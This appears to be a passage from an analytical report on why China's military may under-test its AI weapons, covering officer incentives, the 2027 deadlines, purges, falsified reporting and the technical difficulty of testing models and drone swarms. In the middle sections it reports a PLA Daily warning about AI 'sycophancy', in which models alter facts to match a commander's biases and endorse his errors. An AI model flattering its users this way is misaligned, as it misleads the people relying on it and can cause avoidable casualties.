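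Kania was writing about a whole military in a race and did not discuss how it promotes its officers. She also gave reasons to expect some care. The PLA had several bases for testing weapons and seemed "relatively pragmatic" about safety and reliability. Its leaders prize central control, so they may be reluctant to leave decisions to junior officers, "let alone machines". If a drone attacked the wrong ship during a crisis, it would be a political disaster for the party, and the officer responsible could expect severe punishment. The political system could therefore reward officers for deploying logistics tools quickly but also for being cautious with autonomous weapons.

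### When does testing pay for an officer?

Suppose an officer manages the purchase of the armed drone from the earlier examples. The officer can put it into service this year or hold it back for a full set of trials. All the numbers here are invented.

The officer gets a reward worth 10, such as a promotion, for fielding the drone this year. Trials would delay the reward until the officer has moved to another post, so it would go to a successor. The drone has a 30 per cent chance of failing badly in service without trials, and 10 per cent with them. If it fails, the officer loses 100 if investigators trace the failure to the officer's decision, and nothing otherwise.

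Trials cut the risk of failure by 20 percentage points. The officer's expected benefit from them is 20 multiplied by the probability that a failure is traced back to the officer, and the expected loss is 10. The officer therefore gains from testing only if that probability is above 50 per cent.

| Chance of being traced | Average result without trials | Average result with trials | Better for the officer |
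|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 − 6 = 4 | −2 | Skip the trials |
| 50% | 10 − 15 = −5 | −5 | No difference |
| 80% | 10 − 24 = −14 | −8 | Run the trials |

A failure harms the PLA no matter who gets the blame. If a failure does 100 units of harm and the delay does 10, the trials' benefit of 20 outweighs the delay, and the PLA should want them in every row of the table. But if its leaders expected a war within months, the delay might do 25 units of harm. Skipping the trials would then be a deliberate choice by the leadership, and better incentives for officers would not change it.

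Short postings weaken the officer's incentive to run the trials. Suppose failures are spread evenly over six years of service, and the officer leaves after two. If investigators trace every failure that happens before the officer leaves but none that happen afterwards, the chance of being traced is only one in three, so the officer skips the trials.

The result also depends on how much of the reward the officer would lose by delaying. If it were only 4 of the 10 points, testing would be the better choice for the officer whenever the chance of being traced was above 20 per cent. The PLA could also remove the conflict by withholding the reward until the drone passes its tests. Its acceptance standard, GJB 3677B, could help, because equipment that leaves the factory early gets its final certificate only after passing the remaining tests. It would help only if superiors gave credit for the certificate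 and not for the delivery.

So the argument depends more on how often people face consequences for the failures they cause than on whether officers like fast results, which most probably do.

### How much pressure do the deadlines create?

The PLA has modernization deadlines, and Xi repeats them. In July 2026 he urged the Politburo to fulfil the goals for the PLA's 2027 centenary and make "decisive progress" towards basic modernization, which has a target date of 2035, according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026).

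The 2027 date is the newest of the three main milestones. The 2020 party communiqué that added it called for "boosting the speed of modernization" in areas including personnel and weapons, according to a Pentagon account quoted in Erickson (2021). The Pentagon thought the new date had probably changed the development of certain capabilities, including those that use AI, but had not clearly brought forward the 2035 and 2049 goals. In a March 2021 speech, Xi presented 2027, 2035 and 2049 as near-, medium- and long-term goals, according to the think tank Beyond the Horizon.

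AI is important to these plans. RAND (2026), an American research organisation, analysed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-affiliated journals, along with statements by senior officers. It describes intelligentization as a top priority of Xi's that directly supports the PLA's goals of matching or surpassing the US military by mid-century.

Outsiders don't know what a national deadline requires of the officer who buys a drone, because China has not disclosed the main requirements of the 2027 goals. Officers would have a strong reason to hurry if they had to equip a certain number of brigades with AI-enabled drones, but they would have to test the drones if brigades had to be able to use them reliably under jamming.

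There is little time for long trials before the PLA's centenary on 1 August 2027. A six-month software contract signed in December 2026 would finish by then, but a trial of the drone's model in all four seasons would not. Leaders may accept any date in 2027, in which case a year-long trial would just about fit.

Official commentary puts quality ahead of speed. In June 2026 Jin Jiliang wrote in PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, that slow development was unacceptable and low quality even more so. Jin called 2026 a key year for the centenary goal and argued that having so much catching up to do made quality more important. Jin was writing about military development in general, but an officer who wanted more time to test a system could quote the official line in support, though a superior might not grant the time.

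### What do officers get promoted for?

The party's own complaints are the best evidence that officials chase quick, visible results. According to Zhejiang Daily (2026), Xi told senior officials at the Central Party School in January 2026 that a mistaken view of achievement leads to haste, falsification and showpiece projects, and leaves burdens and hidden dangers behind. The party then ran a study campaign on the "correct view of achievements" for all its members that year.

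The campaign extended to the armed forces. In September, People's Daily reported that units at all levels were studying Xi's remarks on the subject, under a headline about high-quality military modernization. In October, Xiang Xianbiao wrote in PLA Daily that Xi had listed five wrong priorities: starting things over finishing them, the short term over the long term, visible work over hidden work, easy tasks over hard ones, and the part over the whole.

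Cheng Zhifeng, in the same June issue as Jin, linked the problem to how officers are appraised, writing that what superiors assess determines what officers do. To discourage officers from rushing for success, Cheng called for appraisals that cover a longer period and include groundwork as well as visible results. The proposal suggests that existing appraisals did not do this well.

The clearest description of this problem is about civilian government. He Lifeng, a vice-premier, wrote in People's Daily in November that some officials still preferred to build towers and squares while neglecting the pipes underground, and that some talked only of development and paid too little attention to safety and hidden risks. He also complained that plans in some places changed with each new leader. That year's campaign had targeted officials who ignored problems left by their predecessors.

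A successful test of a drone's AI model produces a report and some corrected software, which are less visible than a video of a demonstration flight. If a PLA appraisal rewards visible work, the officer who arranges the demonstration will do better than the one who finds out that the model fails in fog.

Party leaders had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing problem, so their complaints are fairly good evidence that officials in general rush for results. They are weaker evidence about weapons, because none of these articles mentions an AI project or a skipped test, or says how much weight a promotion board gives to delivery dates. The complaints also suggest that the leadership opposes the behaviour, though a campaign of study sessions might do little to change it.

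Political loyalty may matter more than either speed or safety. An official account of party work in the PLA, published by the National Bureau of Statistics (2026), describes efforts to keep the military in the hands of people who are loyal to the party and reliable. Xinhua's *PLA celebrates 99th founding anniversary in march toward world-class military* (2026) also calls loyalty a key factor in the military's victories and transformation. *PLA Watch #27* (Morris, M’Ba and Ho, 2026), which covers the October plenum that ratified the expulsion of 16 senior officers, concludes that Xi continues to pursue political reliability and discipline alongside modernization.

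A preference for loyalty could add to the pressure to rush testing if commanders prove their loyalty by meeting Xi's target dates. But if they prove it mainly through political study, personal ties and a clean record, delivering a drone six months early helps a career less, and the officer in the example has less to lose by running the trials. Outsiders would need equipment officers' promotion records or appraisal forms to tell which is closer to the truth.

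### Who pays when equipment fails?

The PLA has punished many people in the equipment business, but the known cases are mostly about corruption. In July 2023 the Equipment Development Department publicly asked for tips about procurement wrongdoing since October 2017. Li Shangfu had led the department for most of that period. China removed him as defence minister in October 2023, and the party expelled him the following June. The published charges were about bribery and improper influence over appointments, and did not mention failed weapons.

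An officer who takes a bribe to accept a bad drone therefore runs a serious risk. It is much less clear what happens to an honest officer who accepts one because a deadline is near, and the incentive argument is mainly about that officer. The PLA's testing or procurement regulations may penalize this, but only summaries of them are public.

The 2023 investigation casts doubt on the idea that moving to a new post reliably protects an officer, because it went back almost six years. Investigators who reopen a contract to look for bribes may also find that someone skipped the tests. The anti-corruption campaign could therefore raise the chance that skipped tests are traced to an officer, even though safety is not its purpose. *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026) describes continuing disciplinary investigations across the military and the defence industry, alongside continued progress towards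 the 2027 goal.

China's first Zhou-class submarine recently sank at the pier as it prepared for sea trials, an accident that was hard to hide. The Pentagon confirmed the sinking in its 2025 report on the Chinese military, as Erickson (2025) notes in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*. The submarine had not reached its trials, so the accident does not show that anyone skipped them. Haste may have caused it, but so may bad workmanship or bad luck. Outsiders do not know whether anyone was punished.

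AI failures are easier to miss than most equipment failures. A sunken submarine is visible from a satellite, but a model that mistakes one in fifty ambulances for missile launchers shows no outward sign of the fault. If testers never test it on ambulances, the fault may stay hidden until a war. By then the supplier may have updated the model several times, and an investigator would have to work out which version introduced the fault and who approved it. The premise that the consequences come later is therefore more plausible for AI than for most equipment, although this is inferred from how AI works, not observed in the PLA.

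### Are short contracts a sign of neglect?

The most detailed evidence on the PLA's speed comes from Probasco and colleagues, who studied its AI-related requests for proposal from 2023 and 2024. They started from a larger set of tenders, requests for quotations, procurement announcements and notices of intent, and used keywords and a language model to find the more than 9,000 related to AI. The model also translated these and extracted the main details. The researchers then read a large subset and checked the Chinese originals of the requests they analysed.

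Most of the requests had small budgets and short timelines, and many gave the supplier only three to six months after signing the contract. Probasco and colleagues interpret this as experimentation, in which the PLA tries many ideas cheaply, without expecting all of them to work, and quickly finds out which are worth pursuing.

This interpretation seems right for much of the sample. Six months is enough to build software that translates foreign news or predicts fog at sea, and to check roughly how well it works. A prototype that stays in a laboratory also does not need the trials that a weapon needs. Short contracts would be dangerous if units put the prototypes into service without longer trials. The study cannot determine whether this happens, because tenders do not show which projects produced a working system or whether any unit adopted it.

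Some PLA purchase requests do show an interest in measuring performance. Buyers of a deepfake detection tool asked for three benchmark datasets and four detection models. Others wanted cameras with an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million, and some wanted a system to identify faces turned 60 degrees to the side with up to 97 per cent accuracy. At least some PLA buyers therefore write error limits into individual purchases, although no general PLA error limit for AI is public.

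A strict limit in a tender could mean careful testing, or it could be a figure that nobody expected to verify. If the camera figure refers to false matches, testers would need about 30 million independent comparisons without an error to show with 95 per cent confidence that a camera meets it. Comparing every pair among 8,000 photographs gives 32 million comparisons in a few hours of computing, though these are not independent because the same faces recur. Testers have no similar shortcut for a drone that has to recognise real vehicles under netting and smoke.

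The study has other limits that matter for the incentive argument. It gives no percentages, so the short timelines could apply to just over half of the requests or to nine in ten. It does not cover classified purchases or major weapons, and it leaves most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later papers. The evidence analysed so far would therefore mostly exclude systems like the armed drone in the earlier examples, along with many others where skipping a test could kill people.

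Decision-support software is well covered, and it can do harm, since some of the requests were for tools to help with targeting. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA is especially interested in decision support because it doubts the judgment of its own officers. If superiors trust the software more than they trust the officer using it, the officer may be slow to overrule it, and its errors would be more likely to reach a missile unit. A three-month contract is more worrying for a tool like this than for weather prediction.

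The short timelines are only weak evidence that the PLA is careless. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 per cent of careless militaries would issue tenders like these and 60 per cent of careful ones would too. Someone who began with even odds that the PLA was careless would end at about 57 per cent. Documents from after the prototype stage would be more useful evidence, such as a contract for independent trials of the same software or an order to send it to units without such trials.

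### Which parts of Mako's argument have evidence behind them?

Gerald Mako makes the incentive argument more directly than Kania did. In a June 2026 Lieber Institute essay, he writes that the push for AI and the merging of civilian and military work create "powerful incentives to favor speed and scale" over safeguards that engineers build in early and others can audit.

The party control he describes over the big state-owned arms groups is well documented, and the programmes he names are real. In March 2026 the state electronics group CETC demonstrated Atlas, a swarm system in which one operator directed up to 96 drones. CETC claimed that the drones could tell targets apart, divide up tasks and strike with precision. The GJ-11 stealth drone has reached operational testing.

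The Atlas demonstration shows why testing matters. If each of 96 drones proposed one target within ten minutes, the operator would have about six seconds for each. A person can hardly check a target in that time, so the outcome would depend almost entirely on how well the model performs. But the demonstration is not evidence that CETC skipped this testing. CETC institutes helped draft the 2025 group standards that call for independent safety monitors and emergency stops, so the company is working on both speed and safety.

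Mako mostly asserts the claim about incentives. He does not cite a promotion rule, an engineer's account or a case in which officials cut a test to meet a date. He infers the priorities from how little there is about safeguards in public documents, which is weak evidence about a military this secretive. His main example, armed drones, also fits poorly because he is discussing drones built for export, and he says that market demand and operational requirements shaped their autonomy. A manufacturer that leaves out an abort function to keep the price down for a foreign customer is not responding to the PLA's 2027 goals.

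Mako also concedes that central control could, in theory, enforce the same legal standards from research to production. If the CMC made safety tests a condition of every contract, state-owned groups would find it hard to refuse. Party control makes officers respond to whatever the leadership measures, which could be speed or safety.

There are also signs that people in the PLA can discuss AI risks openly without seeming disloyal. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that PLA Daily called for action against AI "sycophancy", in which a model alters facts to match its user's biases, and described it as a "severe threat". Publishing an article is much easier than delaying a programme, so this does not prove that safety takes priority when it conflicts with fast deployment.

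### Don't other militaries want speed too?

Other political systems also reward fast deployment, including that of the United States. Its defense secretary ordered the Pentagon in January 2026 to remove bureaucratic barriers to AI, after cutting the independent test office to about half its size. Probasco and colleagues treat the PLA's short timelines partly as a model, since they recommend that Washington reform its procurement and experiment faster, while adopting AI responsibly. American officers also change posts and want successes to show for their time in each.

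A desire for speed therefore cannot by itself explain why China differs. In the worked example, the difference would have to come from the chance that a failure is traced. If investigators inside the chain of command would trace 30 per cent of failures, the officer skips the trials. If an independent office also publishes test results, and legislators and journalists read them, the chance might rise to 60 per cent, and the officer then runs the trials even though the reward for speed is the same.

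The incentive argument is therefore partly tied to the lack of outside oversight. Outside critics make it harder to hide a failure, so their absence from the Chinese system would make it less risky to rush. The American advantage is also not permanent. The Pentagon's test office is half its former size, so an American programme manager who rushes is more likely to avoid blame than a few years ago.

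The procurement investigation suggests that internal inspectors could give the PLA some of the same effect, but only if they looked as hard for untested software as for bribes. No public evidence shows whether they do.

### Why would hurried officers stay silent?

Even if the political system does reward fast deployment over safety, that would only predict that the PLA tests its AI too little, not that it publishes no safety guidelines. A system that rewards quick, visible results should produce guidelines easily, because writing ten pages of principles takes a few months, delays no weapon, and gives the office that wrote them something to show its superiors. If Xi's complaint about showpiece projects applies to the PLA's AI work, we would expect the PLA to have published guidelines, even if it did little to implement them.

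Weak testing alone does not explain why China has published no guidelines, and at least three further premises could complete the argument. One is that people who benefit from speed block guidelines because they would slow programmes down. A written requirement to test in fog would also give investigators something to check after an accident, making it more likely that they could trace the failure to the officers responsible. But an internal rule would do this just as well as a public one. Officers who feared being traced would therefore try to stop the PLA from adopting any rule, and would have less reason to care whether outsiders could read it.

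A PLA office that wanted to publish general safety guidelines would have had material to start from. The PLA already has general testing regulations, and engineers in the arms industry have written detailed, if flawed, requirements for AI. It therefore seems unlikely that the PLA has neglected safety so much that it has nothing worth publishing.

The last possible explanation is that superiors give no credit for safety documents, so no one bothers to finish one. This is more plausible for a technical standard than for a short list of principles, because a standard takes years of work and few senior officers would read it. But state media reported that Xi signed the order issuing the 2022 testing regulations, so a testing rule can bring its drafters attention at the highest level.

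All three candidates are less convincing as complete explanations when the military is compared with civilian government. Civilian officials work under the same party and, by He Lifeng's account, have the same weakness for quick results, yet their agencies have published AI safety rules. Impatience for results may well make the PLA's testing worse, but explaining why its rules are not public also requires something that sets the military apart, such as its secrecy or its reluctance to be held to a public promise.

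## Do purges discourage officers from reporting failures?

Since 2023, Xi's anti-corruption campaign has hit the PLA's top command especially hard. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear may decide that reporting bad news is dangerous. Testers might then leave failures out of their reports, and the false reports could end up in the data that AI systems use. Offices might also avoid writing candid safety guidelines, because the guidelines would have to describe failures in equipment that senior officers have approved.

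Small misreports at each level of command can add up to a large error. Suppose, with invented figures, that the armed drone from the earlier examples fails 30 of 100 trials in fog. The result passes through four levels of command, and each relabels a fifth of the remaining failures as successes. The report that reaches the top commander then shows only about 12 failures. A planning tool that relied on the same figures would send the drone into fog far too readily.

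### Whom has Xi removed, and why?

In his first five years in power, Xi purged two former vice chairmen of the CMC and two sitting members. In 2023, a series of investigations of senior generals began with the Equipment Development Department, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Cronyism and Failed Promotions*. That department is the most likely to oversee an AI test standard.

*The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) counts 36 generals and lieutenant generals whom China officially purged between 2022 and February 2026. It lists another 65 as missing or potentially purged, mostly because they missed meetings they were expected to attend. Absence is an imperfect sign of a purge, and one missing theatre commander reappeared before losing his post. The confirmed and possible cases together include 41 of the 47 officers who were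 generals in 2022 or became generals later.

The party's fourth plenum in October 2025 approved the expulsion of nine senior officers, including CMC vice chairman He Weidong, according to CNA's *Military Purges at China's Fourth Plenum Have Implications for Readiness* (2025). On 24 January 2026, the Ministry of National Defense announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, who ran the Joint Staff Department.

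The legislature removed both men from the state commission in late August, according to Caixin's *China Removes Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli From Top Military Posts* (2026). The leadership expelled them from the party and the military on 21 September, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026). In May, a military court had given suspended death sentences to two former defence ministers, Wei Fenghe and Li Shangfu. China rarely carries out such sentences, according to JURIST's *China military court hands down suspended death sentence to former defense ministers* (2026).

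The party's fifth plenum, which ended on 29 October, confirmed earlier purges of party and military officials. *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (Mann, 2026) counts 33 party expulsions on that date, which may include cases the party had already announced. The CMC still had only two of its seven seats filled in early November. James Char, a Singapore-based scholar, does not expect Xi to fill the vacant seats before the party congress in late 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026).

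None of the published charges concerns an officer who reported that a weapon did not work. The leadership accused Zhang and Liu of disloyalty, corruption and dereliction of duty, according to The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026). *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) mentions, without endorsing, some analysts' theory that the two men clashed with Xi over the pace of modernization because they believed a political timetable could not produce real joint operations. This theory is the closest thing to a case of officers being punished for candour. If it is true, more junior officers have good reason to keep their doubts about the 2027 goals to themselves.

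Whether purges discourage officers from reporting failures depends on how much a candid report adds to their risk, which the scale of the purges doesn't show. If investigators went after 40 per cent of officers who report failures and 40 per cent of those who hide them, hiding failures would bring no protection. By Lin and colleagues' count, 32 of the 35 generals whom Xi had promoted since 2020 appear to have faced investigation, so caution can't have protected many people at that level. But officers seldom learn exactly why a colleague was purged, and many would respond to that uncertainty by avoiding anything that attracts attention. The count also leaves out everyone below lieutenant general, which would include most of the people who run trials.

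### The rules against faked results

The PLA's disciplinary rules are the best public evidence that officers exaggerate their units' abilities. Revised rules that took effect on 1 January 2026 target "fake combat capabilities", according to The Star's *Chinese military issues new rules to ‘prioritise strict political discipline’* (2025). Lim adds that they warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results", which refers to training soldiers rather than AI models.

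The problem is older than the current purge. China Daily's *CMC specifies punishment for breaches of Party discipline* (2017) reports that a 2017 version of the rules already set penalties for misconduct in training and drills. South China Morning Post's *China's military tackles combat readiness with new regulation* describes another regulation that sent inspectors to supervise training and gave them criteria for identifying malpractice.

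Leaders would be unlikely to keep writing rules against faking results if it almost never happened. But the published accounts of these rules give no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether one unit in fifty fakes its results or one in three. The accounts also don't mention tests of AI.

The 2026 rules punish dishonest reports of success, but they may also make it harder to report failures honestly. They cover "erroneous political views and inappropriate remarks", and the 2017 version included penalties for damaging the military's reputation. A report that the drone fails in fog should not break either rule. An engineer who added that the 2027 deadline had left no time for winter trials would take a greater risk, especially in a document that foreigners could read.

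### Lim's study of PLA Daily

Jaehwan Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, tried to find out how the PLA discusses these problems internally. Lim collected more than 145,000 articles that PLA Daily, the CMC's official newspaper, published between January 2018 and June 2026. About 57,000 of them dealt with AI, command or party control, and most of the analysis uses this subset.

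Lim searched the full text for Chinese keywords and for combinations of phrases that appeared near each other. An article counted as affirming a commander's authority if it explicitly gave a human the final decision or the responsibility for it, with wording such as "the commander decides". Nobody sorted the articles by hand, so the counts measure how often certain wording appears and could miss articles that made the same point indirectly.

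| What Lim counted in PLA Daily | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Articles mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 (2018) | 2,513 (2025) |
| Articles affirming the human commander's final authority over AI | 45 (2018) | 153 (2025) |
| Articles linking AI to training data or data quality | 9 (2018) | 77 (2025); 71 in the first half of 2026 |
| Uses of the term "data fabrication" | 6 (2025) | 24 (first half of 2026) |

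Articles on commanders' authority became 3.4 times as common, but AI coverage as a whole grew 2.6 times. The share of AI articles that discussed commanders' authority rose only from just under 5 per cent to about 6 per cent. The newspaper's editors have therefore mostly continued an old message.

Lim's main finding is that searches of PLA Daily turned up no article arguing that the purges give officers a reason to misreport and that their reports then spoil the data for military AI. The newspaper's writers do discuss poor training data, and terms for false or concealed reporting appear 50 to 70 times a year. Several other combinations of search terms turned up only articles on fraud in civilian statistics, enemy tampering with data and technical flaws in datasets.

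Lim offers two possible explanations for this silence. PLA experts may see the connection but be unable to publish it, because they would be blaming Xi's own campaign for the bad data. The stronger claim is that the institution has not noticed the connection at all. Lim says that open sources cannot settle the question and does not rely on the stronger claim.

The silence is almost no help in choosing between them. PLA Daily publishes only what officials approve, so its editors would reject an article criticising the chairman's purges even if every engineer in the PLA agreed with it. Lim accepts that the newspaper can show which positions the PLA authorises, but not what its officers privately think.

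The PLA can discuss problems in classified reports and closed meetings, so Lim goes too far in arguing that an army cannot address a problem that nobody can mention in the place where it "thinks aloud". A ban on discussing the subject publicly would still do some harm, because private suppliers and university researchers without access to those meetings might never learn that the readiness figures they receive are unreliable.

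### Which AI systems would false reports damage?

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* made a similar argument before Lim did. It predicts that officers who filter intelligence to please their leaders will leave the PLA's AI with sanitised information, but gives no example of an AI system affected in this way.

Lim's version is more precise because it separates systems by the data they use. Decision-support tools that work from readiness assessments, supply records and personnel files are directly exposed to false reporting. Systems that learn mainly from sensors, such as those that recognise vehicles or track submarines, are much less exposed. The example drone's model learns from images, so an officer's exaggerated report of a brigade's readiness does not affect the data it uses to recognise an ambulance.

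Fear could distort the drone's test results, because people record them. This would hide how often the model fails without changing the model itself. Fear could also affect a decision-support tool that learns from simulated battles. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, notes that simulations could supply training data for a future AI "command brain", for which trustworthy data are scarce. If the simulation's designers use the false figure of 12 failures in 100, the simulation will overstate the drone's reliability in every battle fought in fog.

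All of this is still a prediction. Lim writes that every fabricated exercise result becomes training data, but does not identify a PLA model trained on one.

### The warnings PLA Daily does print

PLA Daily has published criticism of AI despite the purges. Lim found one article warning that skewed training data could lead a model to direct fire at secondary targets. Others described models that scored well in evaluations but performed badly outside them because their training data were too narrow. About 340 articles in the collection discuss AI and data, and their number rose steeply during the purges.

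In the June 2026 article on AI "sycophancy", which Liu reports, the writer argued that flattering models could endorse a commander's obvious errors, ignore alternatives and confirm choices already made. As the PLA adopts generative AI for command, intelligence assessment and wargaming, this could lead to miscalculation, unnecessary losses and collateral damage. The writer blamed the way developers train models and the feedback models get from people.

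A nervous staff officer can do the same damage by telling a commander that a bad plan is sound. PLA Daily prints complaints about false reporting by people, so the subject is not forbidden. Blaming the purges for false reports seems to be off limits. But a PLA safety guideline could require tests in fog and checks for flattery without discussing why an officer might hide the results.

### Is AI meant to make up for weak officers?

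In a March 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs* based on thousands of procurement requests, Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul argued that China's leaders do not fully trust the PLA's chain of command. As Lim summarises it, they suggest that the leaders may want decision-support systems to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Nouwens had raised the possibility that leaders facing continued corruption among senior officers could turn to AI-enabled command to overcome potential disloyalty.

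If they are right, false reporting matters more, because leaders would depend most on the tools that are most exposed to it.

PLA Daily's stated position is that AI may process information and propose options, but only a human commander can decide and bear responsibility. Lim found that the newspaper's writers defended this position on operational grounds well over 20 times as often as on grounds of party control. Lim concludes that the PLA has not endorsed replacing commanders with AI, and that Xi would be going against its stated position if he imposed the change.

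The newspaper is weak evidence on this point because it belongs to the commission that Xi chairs. Its editors could hardly refuse if Xi wanted to announce that software would replace commanders' judgment. He may prefer the present wording because it leaves a named officer to blame when an operation fails.

The two positions are also easier to reconcile than Lim suggests. A colonel who accepts the software's first option every time still formally makes the final decision. PLA Daily's writers describe who is responsible, while Bresnick and his co-authors ask whose judgment shapes the choice. A tender can show that a unit wants software to rank targets, but it seldom shows whether the buyer distrusts its officers or only wants to save time. The argument about motive is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one given the PLA's long-standing worries about its officers.

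### Could purges lead to more testing?

Fear could also make officers more careful. In *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?*, Wuthnow examined the biographies of purged officers and found that they fit a clean-up of corruption-prone parts of the PLA better than theories about factions or personal power. On this view, Xi wants a force ready for combat by 2027. Tian Shichen, a former defence ministry official who now heads a Chinese think tank, told The Straits Times that removing corrupt officers strengthens combat effectiveness.

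Investigators who reopen contracts give officers a reason to run the tests and keep thorough records. But whether an officer also reports the failures probably depends on who would look bad.

| When the drone fails | Who looks bad | What a frightened officer would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the PLA accepts it | The supplier | Report the failure and reject the batch |
| After a model update in service | The officer who approved the drone or its update | Play the failure down |
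| During a unit's exercise | The unit's commander | Repeat the exercise in easier conditions |
| After investigators have removed the buyer | The former buyer | Report the failure quickly |

The table's entries are guesses based on incentives, not known cases. If they are right, purges would improve the checks at delivery but weaken later ones. That would be a bigger problem for an AI model than for a lorry, because the model needs new tests whenever its software or surroundings change. Analysts say Xi's discipline campaign now also covers underperforming officials, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. This gives commanders another reason to hide poor results from an exercise.

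Even if officers run more tests at delivery, those tests might not be harder. If investigators check only that the file is complete, the officer can fill it with trials run in clear weather.

Rob Pierce, whose argument Lim summarises, expects that fear of visible failure will lead officers to script exercises and inflate readiness reports. Lin and colleagues found a different effect on exercises. The PLA took 19 days to launch a large drill around Taiwan in April 2025, compared with three or four days for similar ones in 2024. They attribute the delay to the loss of commanders who knew how to plan such exercises. This is good evidence that purges disrupt complicated work, but weak evidence about whether officers report the results honestly.

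### Would fear stop the PLA from writing a guideline?

Fear of punishment explains missing accident reports and test results better than it explains missing guidelines. Officers who report that a particular drone attacked the wrong vehicle will be asked who approved it, but they can advise testers to try fog and netting without admitting that any Chinese system has failed in those conditions.

Engineers in the arms industry were willing to write such requirements during the purge. The 2025 group standards, with their detailed lists of ways an AI system can fail, appeared between September and November, around the time the party expelled the nine officers. The drafters worked under a professional society and did not write in the PLA's name, which may have made the work safer for them. But institutes that depend on PLA contracts would probably not have taken part if describing AI failures in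 general terms were dangerous.

The timing also fits this explanation poorly. The PLA had no published AI safety guideline in early 2023, before the current round of purges, although the Pentagon had published its principles in 2020. The Jamestown Foundation's *CMC Reshapes PLA Political Work System* notes that the CMC also withheld the full text of its new rules on political work, which have nothing to do with testing AI.

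The purges may also have delayed a guideline by removing the people who would approve it. Of 52 key PLA posts that Lin and colleagues examined in February 2026, only 11 had a permanent holder, and acting officers held another 23. Lin and colleagues are unsure whether acting officers have the authority or experience to make larger changes. An acting department head might well leave a new limit on AI weapons for a permanent successor to propose.

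The CMC has still issued other rules, including measures on supervising senior officers in May 2026, according to Caixin's *China's Military Issues New Rules to Tighten Oversight of Senior Officers* (2026). These measures serve the discipline campaign, which is Xi's priority and Zhang Shengmin's speciality. A rule on testing AI would need technical staff to draft it and a senior officer willing to argue for it, and the purges have made such officers harder to find.

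## Does the PLA lack the means to write sound test standards?

The PLA may have published no AI test standard because it has not managed to write a good one. Its engineers may not yet agree on how to test AI weapons, and may lack the data and test ranges to find out which error limits are realistic. Chinese experts have complained in print about most of these problems since 2020, so the difficulty is real. But it explains the missing test standard better than the missing principles, which can be written without test data.

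### Why is AI hard to test?

Testers cannot try every situation that an AI weapon might meet. Testing the example drone's model on 10 types of vehicle, with 5 kinds of camouflage, 5 kinds of light, 6 kinds of weather, 8 kinds of terrain and 4 heights, would involve 48,000 combinations. The trial would need 14.4 million images to have 300 for each combination, which is enough to show an error rate below 1 in 100.

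So testers have to take a sample, which can miss rare but serious weaknesses. If the model always fails in 48 of the combinations, a random sample of 1,000 has more than a one in three chance of missing them all. These failures might matter little in ordinary use, where those conditions are rare, but an enemy who discovers that a certain netting defeats the model in low light can use that netting every night.

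Combat data would help testers choose realistic conditions, but the PLA has no recent war to draw it from. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a CSET study of Chinese journals, collects several complaints about the alternatives. Exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat, and simulations are slow and expensive. Even battle data can be hard to label correctly, because the enemy is trying to deceive the sensors. Experts from the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that some military data was still on paper and seldom digitised. If units also falsify their exercise results, the remaining records are even less useful.

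Developers and testers need separate data, so a small set must be split between them. Suppose the PLA has 400 real photographs of a foreign launcher under netting. If engineers train the model on 300, only 100 remain for the test, and even a perfect score would show only that the model misses fewer than about 3 in 100. Synthetic images could fill the gap, but if developers and testers use the same simulator, the model may have learned the simulator's mistakes, and the test would not reveal this.

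Updates add to the work because they can raise a model's average score while making it worse at something important. Suppose a new version corrects 30 errors on 1,000 test images but gets 20 images wrong that the old version got right. Accuracy rises from 95 to 96 per cent, but all 20 new errors could be on images of ambulances.

The schedule can be as much of a problem as the cost. If a full trial takes eight weeks and the supplier updates the model every four, no version in service will be both current and fully tested. The United States has the same problem. *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2025) notes that the US Navy has shown it can update combat software during a deployment.

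### How a swarm can fail when every drone passes

Parts that work well alone can fail together, so some experts in Bresnick's study wanted every supplier, from device makers to network providers, to test its product before anyone linked the products. The combined system then needs its own tests. For a swarm, this means testing each drone alone and then again as part of the group.

Suppose 20 copies of the example drone fly over an ambulance, and each has a 2 per cent chance of labelling it a missile launcher. Each drone would pass a test that allows 1 error in 50, but the swarm's chance of attacking the ambulance also depends on how the drones share their labels and whether they tend to make the same mistake at the same time.

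| Rule for attacking | If the drones' errors are independent | If all the drones err together |
|---|---|---|
| One drone's label is enough | 33% | 2% |
| Three drones must agree | 0.7% | 2% |

Requiring three drones to agree is no safeguard if fog misleads all 20 in the same way. Real drones would share some errors but not all, because they use the same model but see the ambulance from different angles. Testers can find out how often the drones err together only by flying them as a group or simulating the group well.

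Sensors on a single aircraft can fail in a similar way. *Recent Progress of AI-Based Intelligent Air-Confrontation Technology Test and Verification Framework*, a 2025 paper from the Chinese Flight Test Establishment and Northwestern Polytechnical University, gives an example from the J-10B/C, a Chinese fighter used for test flights. Under strong jamming, the radar readings jumped while the optical readings stayed stable. The software that combined the two produced a distorted picture because its engineers had not tuned it for such extreme conditions. A test of the optical sensor alone would not have found this fault.

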